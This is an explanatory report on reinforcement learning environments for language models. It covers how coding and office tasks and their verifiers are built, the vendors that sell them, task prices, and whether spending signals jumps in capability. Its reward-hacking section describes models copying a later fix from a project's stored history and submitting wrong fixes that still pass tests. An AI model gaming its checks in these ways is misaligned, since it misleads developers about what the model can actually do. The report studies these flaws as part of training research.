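# Investment in reinforcement learning environments as an early sign of jumps in AI capability

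## Training environments, tasks and verifiers

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting in which an AI developer has a language model practise a type of work and automatically scores each attempt. The setting might be a software project with a bug, a copy of a spreadsheet program or a mock shopping site. Developers build many of these environments themselves and buy others from specialist companies, and a distinct market for them has grown since 2025. Spending is very uneven across fields, with coding receiving the most and office tasks growing quickly.

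That unevenness suggests a possible early warning. If developers pay for practice in financial analysis before their models get good at it, someone tracking the payments could see the improvement coming. Whether this works depends partly on the mechanics of training, because a developer can buy many tasks that don't improve its model.

### The training loop

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Developers first set these through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of existing text. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), which works by trial and error. The developer gives the model a task in a prompt, and the model makes several attempts, which differ because it picks each piece of text partly at random. A program scores the attempts, and the training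 algorithm adjusts the weights so that whatever the model did in the high-scoring ones becomes more likely. The developer then repeats the process with new tasks.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for updating a model's weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in training the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model. GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its score minus the average score of all attempts at the same task, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose a model tries a bug fix eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

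Even a modest academic run repeats this thousands of times. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with nine billion weights for 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, a total of 10,240 attempts.

### What the model acts in, and what scores it

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research institute Epoch AI, and most people in the industry would recognise their definitions. An environment consists of the actions available to the model (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as files or a simulated application. A task consists of a prompt that states an objective, and a verifier, or grader, that measures whether or how far the model met it.

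In an environment built from a code repository, the model gets an operating system, a snapshot of a software project's files, and tools to edit and run them. The task is to fix a particular bug, and the verifier runs the project's tests and checks that they pass. In an environment built around a working clone of Excel, one task might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region from a raw dataset, and the verifier compares the model's table with a reference solution.

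People use these terms loosely, partly because older RL theory treats scoring as part of the environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formally separates the environment from the task. It defines an environment as a set of possible states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action. A task adds a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count, and a stopping point. One environment can therefore have any number of tasks.

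The number of tasks per environment varies a lot by field. Barber and Denain report that a single spreadsheet clone may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one, and most mathematics problems need no environment because the model only has to write an answer. The number of environments a developer has bought is therefore a poor guide to how much practice it has bought, and an even worse one when comparing across fields.

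Some verifiers are strict programs. In one task from *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), the model must sort a list of apartments by price and name the first, and a short script checks the answer. Other verifiers give partial credit. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses broken training jobs for AI models as its tasks, and its verifier awards separate points for the right diagnosis, intermediate quantities and corrected settings. When no program can check the work, as with a slide deck or a legal memo, another language model grades it against a written rubric.

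Combining a language model judge with a code check may work better than using either alone. *Agent World Model* (2026) compares three kinds of verifier on otherwise similar training. On a test of calling software functions correctly, the smallest model scored 51.9 when trained with only a language model as judge, 55.7 with only a code check, and 64.5 when the judge also received the code check's results. Used alone, the code check erred mostly by rejecting good work when the simulated environment had glitches.

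### How a public code change becomes a task

Coding is the clearest example of how training environments are made, because most of the raw material is public. GitHub, where programmers keep their projects, holds millions of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers merge or reject. Many are written to resolve an issue, a written bug report or request. When such a pull request is merged, it already contains most of a training task: a description of the problem, the code before the fix, the fix and often new tests.

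In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) at the cloud company Nebius automated the conversion of pull requests into tasks. They began with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 mostly Python projects with permissive licences. They kept the roughly 153,400 in which the maintainers had merged the change and resolved the issue, and the change touched one to 15 files and added or altered tests. They then split each change into the edits to test files and the fix itself. The model under training receives the issue and the old code, but neither part of the change.

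Next the software has to run, which is hard because every project needs its own set of supporting packages. A language model read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, which produced a working setup for at least one task in 31% of the projects.

The last step checks whether the result is usable for training. The pipeline runs the new tests on the old code, and at least one must fail. It then applies the real fix and reruns the tests. The failed tests must now pass and the others must still pass. Makers of computer-use tasks use the same kind of check. *UI-Mate* (2026), which deals with models that operate graphical programs, requires a verifier to score the starting state 0 and a finished reference state 1 before the task goes into training.

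The final count was 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report the same yield of 21,336 from about 450,000 in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a widely read analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, but they get two details wrong. They write that a change had to affect more than one file, but the filter allowed single-file fixes. They also describe the 450,000 as the contents of GitHub's public archive, when it was already a selection from it.

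The second mistake matters more, because the yield depends almost entirely on the starting pool. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 20 programming languages and published every stage of the filtering, starting from all the pull requests collected. Two other 2026 pipelines, *SWE-Next* and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, also report their starting pools.

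| Pipeline | Starting pool | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badertdinov and colleagues (2025) | about 450,000 Python pull requests already linked to issues | 21,336 | 4.7% |
| Badertdinov and colleagues (2026) | 29.5 million pull requests of any kind | 32,079 | 0.1% |
| *SWE-Next* | 102,582 before-and-after pairs of code versions | 2,308 | 2.2% |
| *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | 6 million pull requests | 100,000 | 1.7% |

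The last of these gets more out of its pool partly because an AI agent writes tests for it, so the pipeline doesn't depend on tests that programmers had already written. Kourabi and Patel describe another way to deal with the shortage, in which a language model plants bugs in working code and keeps each bug that breaks at least one existing test.

Outsiders can mostly only guess how closely the big developers follow these recipes. Kourabi and Patel say only that they expect the labs to automate the work in this way. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese company MiniMax's models, confirms that the company collects GitHub pull requests and extracts the same two sorts of test, those that must go from failing to passing and those that must keep passing. The process is also cheap. For the 20-language collection, the language-model calls that worked out how to install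 some 21,700 projects would cost roughly $1,900 at commercial prices, so a developer can add thousands of public coding tasks without buying anything an outsider would notice.

### Why a task needs both successes and failures

GRPO compares each attempt at a task with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. If all the attempts in a group of eight fail, or all succeed, every advantage is 0 and the weights don't change, so the developer has paid for the computing without the model learning anything.

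Barber and Denain's interviewees care a great deal about pass rates. Several wanted a model to pass a task at least around 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One said that a developer might discard a task and move on to harder ones once the model passes it around 70% of the time.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *n* attempts is mixed, meaning it contains both a success and a failure, with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a task with a 2% pass rate, a group of eight is mixed only about 15% of the time, a group of 64 about 73% and a group of 128 about 92%. The floor on pass rates therefore depends partly on how many attempts a developer can run, since more attempts make it possible to train on harder tasks. The ceiling reflects the smaller room for improvement on easier tasks. At a 70% pass rate, a group of eight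 is still mixed about 94% of the time, so the task still provides a training signal, but the same compute would probably produce more improvement on a harder one.

Task difficulty is relative to a particular model at a particular time. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, expecting the ones at zero to become learnable after some training. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that another training recipe, DAPO, instead drops every prompt on which no attempt succeeds.

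A pass rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the task may be either hard or broken. The check on old and new code shows only that the original programmer's fix can earn the reward, not that other correct fixes can. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 coding tasks, to tell hard tasks from broken ones. They had two families of language models examine each test condition. Where a condition looked unfair, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue, and the audit counted an error only if the tests rejected that fix. Their model had failed all eight attempts at 77 of the 512 tasks in a training set, and 57 of those 77 (74%) had a test that rejected correct work. Among tasks the model sometimes solved, the share was 20%. Human labels from a separate project put the two figures at 61% and 21%.

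One of the flawed tasks went from zero passes in eight attempts to seven in eight after the auditors added one sentence to its description. Most of the others remained unsolved. Over the whole training run, the model earned a reward on 0.8% of its attempts at the flawed never-solved tasks, compared with 7.6% at the never-solved tasks that passed the audit.

Auditing the tasks improved the finished model modestly. Zhang and colleagues trained a model separately on two sets of 512 tasks of similar difficulty, one original and one audited. The audited set gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two coding benchmarks, averaged over three runs each. On the benchmark that is harder to game, the model trained on the original tasks finished no better than it had started. Removing only the never-solved tasks didn't produce the gain, because some tasks the model sometimes solves also have unfair tests.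 Averaged over the two benchmarks, the audited tasks raised the model's score by 3.9 points and the original ones by 1.4, though a purchase order would look the same for both sets. This was one small model with a short training run, and larger developers presumably check their tasks more carefully.

### Reward hacking

A verifier can also make the opposite error and reward work the model hasn't done. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a simple example. A coding task places the model in an old version of a project, but if the builder was careless, the project's stored history still contains later versions, including the one with the real fix. The model can find that version and copy it. The tests pass, the attempt gets full marks, and training makes the model more likely to look up the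 answer next time. Interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as their most important measure of quality, even though they thought models had become less prone to it over the past year.

Less blatant cases are common. A test suite covers only what its author thought of, so a model can pass it with a fix that handles the reported problem but breaks something nearby. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct fixes that had passed the tests on their audited tasks and confirmed that 26% were wrong. They could not determine whether another 37% were correct. When they added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes and trained again, scores on the two benchmarks didn't detectably change. This result is hard to interpret because the benchmarks also rely on ordinary tests and may accept the same kinds of wrong fix. Scores can therefore rise more than ability does, both in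 training and on the public tests that outsiders use to follow progress.

### From o1 to a standard stage of training

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the model o1 that September and credited a large-scale RL algorithm that trains the model to use its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to Barber and Denain, o1 was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a paper that made a version of the method public. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include later work, DeepSeek's first-stage model learned only from simple rules that checked whether the answer matched, the code ran correctly and the output followed the required format. By the end of 2025, every notable AI lab had released at least one model of this kind,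 according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison in *2025* (2025).

In the widely cited *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes that developers previously had a stable recipe of pretraining, then fine-tuning on example answers, then RL on human preferences. In 2025 they added a fourth major stage, which he calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It can run far longer than the two older fine-tuning stages, which are short, and it delivered so much ability per dollar that developers gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining. He therefore attributes most of the year's progress to longer RL runs on models of roughly the same size. Kourabi and Patel similarly report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, though they are analysts describing the company's training from outside.

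Karpathy attributes the staying power of the new stage to rewards that are objective and "non-gameable". The interviews and the SWE-Gym audit suggest that coding rewards, at least, are easier to game than he implies. His claim that models "spike" in ability near domains with verifiable rewards, and stay erratic elsewhere, matters more for tracking investment. He says this has made him lose trust in benchmarks. A benchmark with automatic scoring is nearly a training environment already, so a developer can build similar environments and raise the score without improving the model much at other tasks.

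## Who buys and sells environments, and what the money pays for

Software engineers build the environments, and people who know the relevant field write the tasks, solve them and decide how to score attempts. Kourabi and Patel describe AI developers paying finance professionals, doctors and lawyers for this expert work, usually through a contracting firm and for at least three months at a time.

Most of the public information about the market for environments comes from people with a stake in it. Vendors announce their own revenue, and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees run start-ups that sell environments. SemiAnalysis, which published Kourabi and Patel's analysis, sells investment research, and Kourabi and Patel present many of their claims about private contracts as guesses ("we believe"). The numbers are probably accurate to within an order of magnitude.

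### The specialist vendors

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. The start-ups differ mainly in the kind of work they simulate.

Mechanize focuses on software engineering. Three former Epoch AI researchers launched it in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. Their background matters a little because Epoch AI also published Barber and Denain's interviews. Çelebi (2025), in *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents*, reported that Mechanize was working with Anthropic and offering engineers up to $500,000 a year. In August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology non-exclusively, so Mechanize could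 still license the same technology to others. Google had completed the hiring deal by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays Business Insider's reporting in Chinese. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the talks, so the final sum may differ.

Fleet sells copies of office applications such as Salesforce and Excel. The Information, citing a person who knew about Fleet's fundraising, put its annualized revenue at more than $60 million by mid-2026, up from $1 million in late 2025. Fleet multiplies its latest quarter's revenue by four to get this number, so it had earned about $15 million in that quarter, which could have come from a few large contracts.

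Halluminate, a company with nine employees, sells environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that four of the top five American developers of closed models pay for them, and that annualized revenue is in the mid-eight figures, or very roughly $50 million (Shao 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). The company tests models on financial work, finds where they fail and builds environments aimed at those failures, so the benchmark it released in August 2026 also serves as a description of what it has to sell.

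Three other vendors each simulate several office jobs. Deeptune covers accountants, customer support staff and the engineers who keep software services running, according to Fortune (2026). Bespoke Labs builds imitation companies with code, system logs, support tickets, email and chat threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration. Its verifiers check both the result and how the model reached it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*.

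Prime Intellect instead runs an open hub where anyone can publish or use environments, and it sells computing power for training, mainly to smaller developers. In *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, which also backs Fleet, Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect describe helping customers train their own agents. Prime Intellect has offered bounties for new environments covering well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and AI research problems. Çelebi notes that Karpathy is an investor, which may influence his enthusiasm for verifiable rewards. Karpathy has also said that he is optimistic about environments but pessimistic about reinforcement learning as the way to learn from them.

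### The data-labelling firms move in

Before environments became popular, developers spent heavily on people who labelled data or wrote example answers for models to imitate. Scale AI, one of the biggest suppliers, had more than $1.4 billion of revenue in 2024, according to Kourabi and Patel. After Meta absorbed most of the company in 2025, several rival developers stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see which data they were ordering. Scale AI has since moved towards environments. Shao reports that the company said in February 2026 that environments featured in nearly half of its new data-training projects.

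Surge took much of the business Scale AI lost. Çelebi gives its 2024 revenue as $1.2 billion, while Kourabi and Patel put its annual rate closer to $1 billion. Both figures include a lot of work unrelated to environments. In 2025 Surge created a separate internal group to build environments, and Kourabi and Patel think Surge also supplies the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. Turing, another labelling company, has specialised in copies of websites.

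Mercor began as a recruiting platform, which gave it a large pool of professionals who could write tasks. By September 2025 it was building environments for coding, healthcare and law, and it then began buying competitors. In February 2026 it acquired Sepal AI, which makes training data, benchmarks and environments, according to Orrick's *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026). In July it bought Deeptune for an undisclosed price. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had invested his own money in Deeptune less than four months earlier, and SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) quotes him as saying he did so largely with a purchase in mind. In *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* (2026), Foody justifies the purchase by arguing that models pass exams but stall on the first real task an entry-level employee could handle, because they lack practice.

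By November Mercor was also selling to ordinary companies. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes businesses further training openly available models on their own work. This will make Mercor's revenue harder to interpret, since a rise could come from a bank or an insurer rather than the developer of a leading model.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind buy

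Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies. They write that it is often a new vendor's first customer, offers exclusive contracts and sometimes advises on how to build the environments. They think it wants many interchangeable suppliers so that prices fall, and that it also benefits from a busy market because venture investors end up subsidising the vendors. Coding remained its main interest, with computer use a high priority and biology growing.

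According to the same account, OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall because it has more projects to supply. It bought copies of hundreds of websites for ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for users. It also runs an internal platform for contractors and is hiring its own data staff, partly to avoid paying vendors' margins.

At Google DeepMind, individual research teams choose which environments to buy, mostly for coding and computer use and especially for machine learning work. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Drive, so it doesn't need to pay start-ups for imitations of office software. Low spending by Google on office environments would therefore be weak evidence about whether it trains models for office work. The Mechanize deal suggests that Google does pay outsiders when it wants expertise in coding.

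### Four sums that all get called "investment"

In coverage of this market, "investment" can mean developers' purchases of environments, their in-house building, venture funding of vendors, or the computing power used for RL. The amounts differ greatly and go to different people.

The best-known figure for spending on RL environments comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* repeats the claim in those terms, but other accounts change it. Çelebi writes of a reported plan to allocate the money, ForkLog's *Office AI* mentions rumours of "up to" $1 billion, and IEEE Spectrum says labs are investing billions.

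ForkLog also reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. These figures combine environments with other expert labour.

Neither company's actual spending has been published. Barber and Denain could only repeat The Information's figure, and coverage of the vendors up to November 2026 gives revenue for individual sellers but not total spending for any buyer.

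Reported contract sizes offer a rough check on Anthropic's $1 billion figure. Barber and Denain's interviewees put a typical contract at six to seven figures per quarter. If Anthropic had divided the $1 billion equally among 15 vendors, each would have received about $17 million per quarter, well above that range. Fleet had a quarter of about $15 million by mid-2026, but that came from all its customers combined. Anthropic could have reached $1 billion if most of the money went to large firms like Surge and Mercor, or if it added many vendors during the year. The specialist start-ups of early 2026 look too small to have received that much.

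**In-house building.** Developers also pay their own staff to make environments. One founder interviewed by Barber and Denain had seen "substantially more in-housing" recently. According to Barber and Denain, developers do this to avoid vendors' margins, keep their priorities confidential and use their own expertise in fields like AI research. xAI has hired its own tutors since it started. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. Most of the cost of in-house building is wages, which are hard to distinguish from the rest of the payroll.

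Some deals are hard to classify. Google paid for both a licence and a team in its Mechanize deal. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups mainly for their private code, which can be turned into new coding tasks. Developers also form partnerships with software companies, as Anthropic has with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Barber and Denain think these companies often help to build environments or tasks, though the terms are private.

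**Venture funding.** This is the easiest money to see, because start-ups announce it.

| Company | Field | Reported funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize | software engineering | $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation, announced early 2026 | The Next Web |
| Deeptune | accounting, customer support, software operations | $43 million, March 2026 | Fortune |
| Bespoke Labs | simulated companies, including their software systems | $40 million over two rounds, July 2026 | Dina |
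| Fleet | copies of office applications | at least $50 million under discussion at about $750 million, by mid-2026 | The Information |
| Halluminate | finance | $30 million, October 2026 | Shao |
| Plato | office and healthcare administration | $16 million, October 2026 | Stanciuc |
| Mercor | most professional fields | $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, November 2026 | Foody |

The five specialists with completed rounds together raised about $138 million, less than a fifth of Mercor's round. Only part of Mercor's money goes to environments, since it also pays for recruiting, evaluation and the new business with ordinary companies. Mercor's valuation had been $10 billion in July, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026).

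Venture funding is a poor measure of what developers buy. Halluminate had raised only $8.5 million before October 2026, by which time it claimed tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue and a profit. The Information cites revenue growth as one reason for Fleet's new funding round. In both cases developers were paying before the investors came in, so someone watching only venture rounds would have noticed the demand late.

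The investors may be more informative. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have personally invested in Bespoke Labs and Halluminate. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown invested in Deeptune, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, invested in Plato. These people are likely to know which kinds of task are useful in training, though they may also just have better access to popular funding rounds.

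Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. That figure covers all research, and RL's share is unknown. A billion dollars spent on environments would equal about 5% of the $19 billion. They expect Anthropic, too, to keep spending far more on computing than on environments.

Some large published figures fit none of these headings. A caption in Fortune's story on Deeptune puts the global reinforcement learning market at $11.6 billion, but that market is far broader than environments for language models. Stanciuc mentions that the training company micro1 will spend $1 billion on company data, which is a supplier's budget for raw material, not a developer's order.

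### What environments and tasks cost

A copy of a website typically costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel. The developer pays once and can reuse the copy for later models. A faithful copy of a complicated product costs much more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for something like Slack, the workplace chat program. At $20,000 each, 500 website copies would cost $10 million, so OpenAI's purchases for ChatGPT Agent can't have been a large part of a billion-dollar budget.

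Tasks cost extra, and several interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000 each. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy between 150 and 2,500 tasks if they paid for nothing else.

Much of this pays for experts' time. About a fifth of contractors at Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI, earn more than $90 an hour, according to company figures cited by ForkLog. At $90, a $200 task pays for a little over two hours of work and a $2,000 task for about 22, before the vendor takes anything for engineering, checking or profit. Vendors also have to pay for running models. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries.

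Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the vendor resell the same work. The extra money buys no more practice for the developer's model, only assurance that rivals won't have the same tasks. Comparing two companies' spending without knowing the terms could therefore misjudge their relative amounts of practice by a factor of five.

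### Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks

Mechanize's founders think tasks should cost more. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) start from the cost of training on a single task. At the time, xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for its model Grok 4, where a token is a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. The founders treat this price as the real cost of computing, since a chip running practice attempts can't serve paying customers at the same time.

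They then estimate how much text the model produces. In their experience, an attempt at a demanding task in August 2025 ran to about 100,000 tokens. The average length was growing about fivefold a year, so they projected 500,000 tokens for the following year. With 64 attempts per task, the group size DeepSeek used for R1, the calculation is:

- one attempt: 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50
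- one training run: $7.50 × 64 attempts = $480
- five uses of the task across research and production runs: $480 × 5 = $2,400

The same calculation with 100,000 tokens gives $96 per run, or $480 over five uses. This is the basis for their other claim, that paying much less than about $500 per task was already inefficient in August 2025.

The conclusion about price rests on the idea that tasks and computing complement each other. If a developer is going to spend $2,400 running a task, it makes little sense to save money by buying a bad one for $100. Erdil and colleagues therefore predicted that within about a year developers would prefer quality to quantity, and would likely soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They also expected developers to move from automatically generated tasks to ones that full-time experts build over months. Mechanize sells the second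 kind, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there.

The estimated lifetime computing cost falls from $2,400 to $300 with groups of eight instead of 64. The $15 price includes whatever margin xAI earned, so it overstates the cost for any developer with spare chips.

A bigger weakness is the essay's step from computing cost to purchase price. Bad tasks do waste computing, but that doesn't imply that developers should spend similar amounts on computing and tasks. The right split depends on how much a more expensive task improves the trained model, which the essay doesn't estimate. Developers can also improve task quality in ways other than spending more. In the SWE-Gym audit, language models found many of the unfair tests, and a small model trained on the corrected tasks improved more.

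### Did the price forecast come true?

The best evidence on prices is from early 2026, about halfway through the forecast period. The top of Barber and Denain's range of $200 to $2,000 was already close to the "few thousand dollars" Mechanize predicted, but most of the range was well below it. Their interviewees didn't specify whether these prices were for exclusive sales. If they were for shared tasks, exclusive ones would have cost about $800 to $10,000, and many developers would already have been paying what Mechanize predicted. No comparable prices have been published for August 2026, when the forecast period ended.

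Developers were still using cheap tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. Buying a similar number from a vendor at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

Halluminate's experience gives some support to Mechanize's view. Wu told Shao that his environments have to roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. That is about a threefold to fourfold increase per year. If costs rise at a similar rate, a developer with a constant budget will get fewer tasks each year, and rising spending won't necessarily mean more practice.

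### What a billion dollars would buy

The number of tasks $1 billion buys depends almost entirely on the price per task. The last column below gives the estimated cost of training on all of them, using Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Computing cost to train on them all |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5,000,000 | $12 billion |
| $500 | 2,000,000 | $4.8 billion |
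| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |
| $10,000 (a $2,000 task at five times the price for exclusivity) | 100,000 | $240 million |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $120 million |

The first row is implausible. Five million tasks would need about $12 billion of computing, nearly two-thirds of the amount projected for all of OpenAI's research in 2026, and Anthropic is a smaller company. If Mechanize's estimate is anywhere near right, a developer that spent $1 billion in a year would have to buy mostly expensive tasks, or spend much of the money on other things, such as website copies, exclusivity or experts who grade answers. Even at $20,000 per task, $1 billion would buy twice as many tasks as DeepSeek used for V3.2.

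The same sum could therefore buy anything from tens of thousands of tasks to a few million. A report that a developer had spent $1 billion on finance environments would show that it cared about finance, but the amount of practice its models got would remain uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

### Money spent on poor environments

Many of the environments on the market are poor. One researcher told Barber and Denain that there are sound reasons to train on copies of websites, but that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Vibe coding means having an AI write software without checking it carefully. If a button on the copy does nothing, the model may fail a task it could have done on the real site, or learn a workaround that is useless anywhere else.

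Verifiers take more work to build than they seem to. A founder said that making one resistant to reward hacking takes "many many iterations". A researcher pointed out that many solutions to a coding task pass the tests but some are better engineered than others, and ordinary tests don't measure the difference. Training on such tasks teaches a model to pass tests, but most buyers also want well-engineered code.

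Spending more doesn't easily solve these problems, because vendors are short of people who can manage the work. Interviewees said that finding experts is fairly easy, but that it is hard to keep them motivated, check their solutions and make sure they aren't just handing the job to a language model. One founder said that the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of adding tasks at the required quality. Çelebi reports that Sherwin Wu of OpenAI, which buys environments, complained that too few specialist start-ups can keep up with what the leading developers need.

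A bad task also wastes computing. By Mechanize's figures, a developer that buys a broken task for $200 and discards it after one training run loses another $480 in computing. This is the strongest part of Mechanize's case, and it holds even if tasks don't cost thousands of dollars.

Developers use some environments as benchmarks instead of for RL, although one vendor employee said that requests for RL were 10 to 20 times more common. They use others to collect good solutions, which they then train a model to imitate. A founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer this second use because large-scale RL is hard to run. Vendors often can't tell how a customer uses the tasks it has bought.

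## What counts as a capability spike and as an early sign of one

Even if an outsider found out how much a developer had spent on finance tasks in a given year, they could not yet judge whether the spending gave early warning of a jump in financial ability. They would first have to decide what counts as a jump and how much of it people could have predicted without the spending data. Scores on most AI tests rise over time, so a rise after a purchase proves very little.

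### Measuring a spike against a domain's own trend

A capability spike is a rise in AI ability in one domain to well above that domain's earlier trend. A domain is any field of work in which testers can measure ability separately, such as mathematics, coding or financial analysis.

The research group AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology partly to forecast AI, measures a jump in progress by how many years ahead of the previous trend it is. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 with a new invention. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend.

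AI Impacts ignores departures from trend of less than ten years, which is too coarse for language models, but the same calculation works in months. Suppose scores on a finance test had been rising 2 points a month, and a model released three months after the previous one scores 24 points higher. That is 12 months of progress in three, so the model is nine months ahead of trend. A tracker has to judge whether nine months is enough to call a spike, and should do so before looking at the results.

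If a metric stalls and then makes up all the missed progress at once, AI Impacts doesn't count that as a jump. This rule is useful because developers release models at irregular intervals. After two surprisingly large advances in a row, AI Impacts treats the faster pace as the new trend. A domain that has improved very quickly for years is therefore not spiking, so coding could be improving faster than any other domain without having any spikes.

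Whether a result counts as a spike can depend on which earlier trend it is compared with. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that started from a best measured horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster guessed 24, in case the recent pace was faster, but decided about a month later that this was too low. A five-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 16 hours after a year, while one that doubles every four months reaches 40. A model with a 30-hour horizon at that point would be a spike relative to the slower trend but would fall short of the faster one.

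Raw percentages cause another problem, because test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by assuming that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, α reflects how widely the difficulty of its questions varies, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Suppose α(C − D) rises by exactly 2 every year, starting at −4. The scores will be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Ability has grown at a constant rate, but the yearly gains are about 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. Someone reading the percentages would see a spike in the second year and a slump in the fourth.

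### Jumps that have other causes

Sometimes the whole field speeds up. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the best models' ability over time, and found that the rate of improvement rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase. After that date, a domain that only kept pace with the field would have beaten its own earlier trend.

A tracker can separate a domain spike from general improvement by comparing a model's score on a test with the score its general ability predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Ho and colleagues' scale of general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bugs from software projects, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code than on images. To count as a domain spike, a rise should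 be large compared with both past progress in the domain and the field's progress over the same months.

Even a field-wide acceleration is hard to detect reliably. Ho and colleagues created artificial data in which the pace of progress doubled at a known date. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months. But when the data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. A single domain has far fewer scores, so false spikes are probably at least as common there. They would weaken any test of spending as an indicator, because even complete and accurate spending data can't predict spikes that didn't happen.

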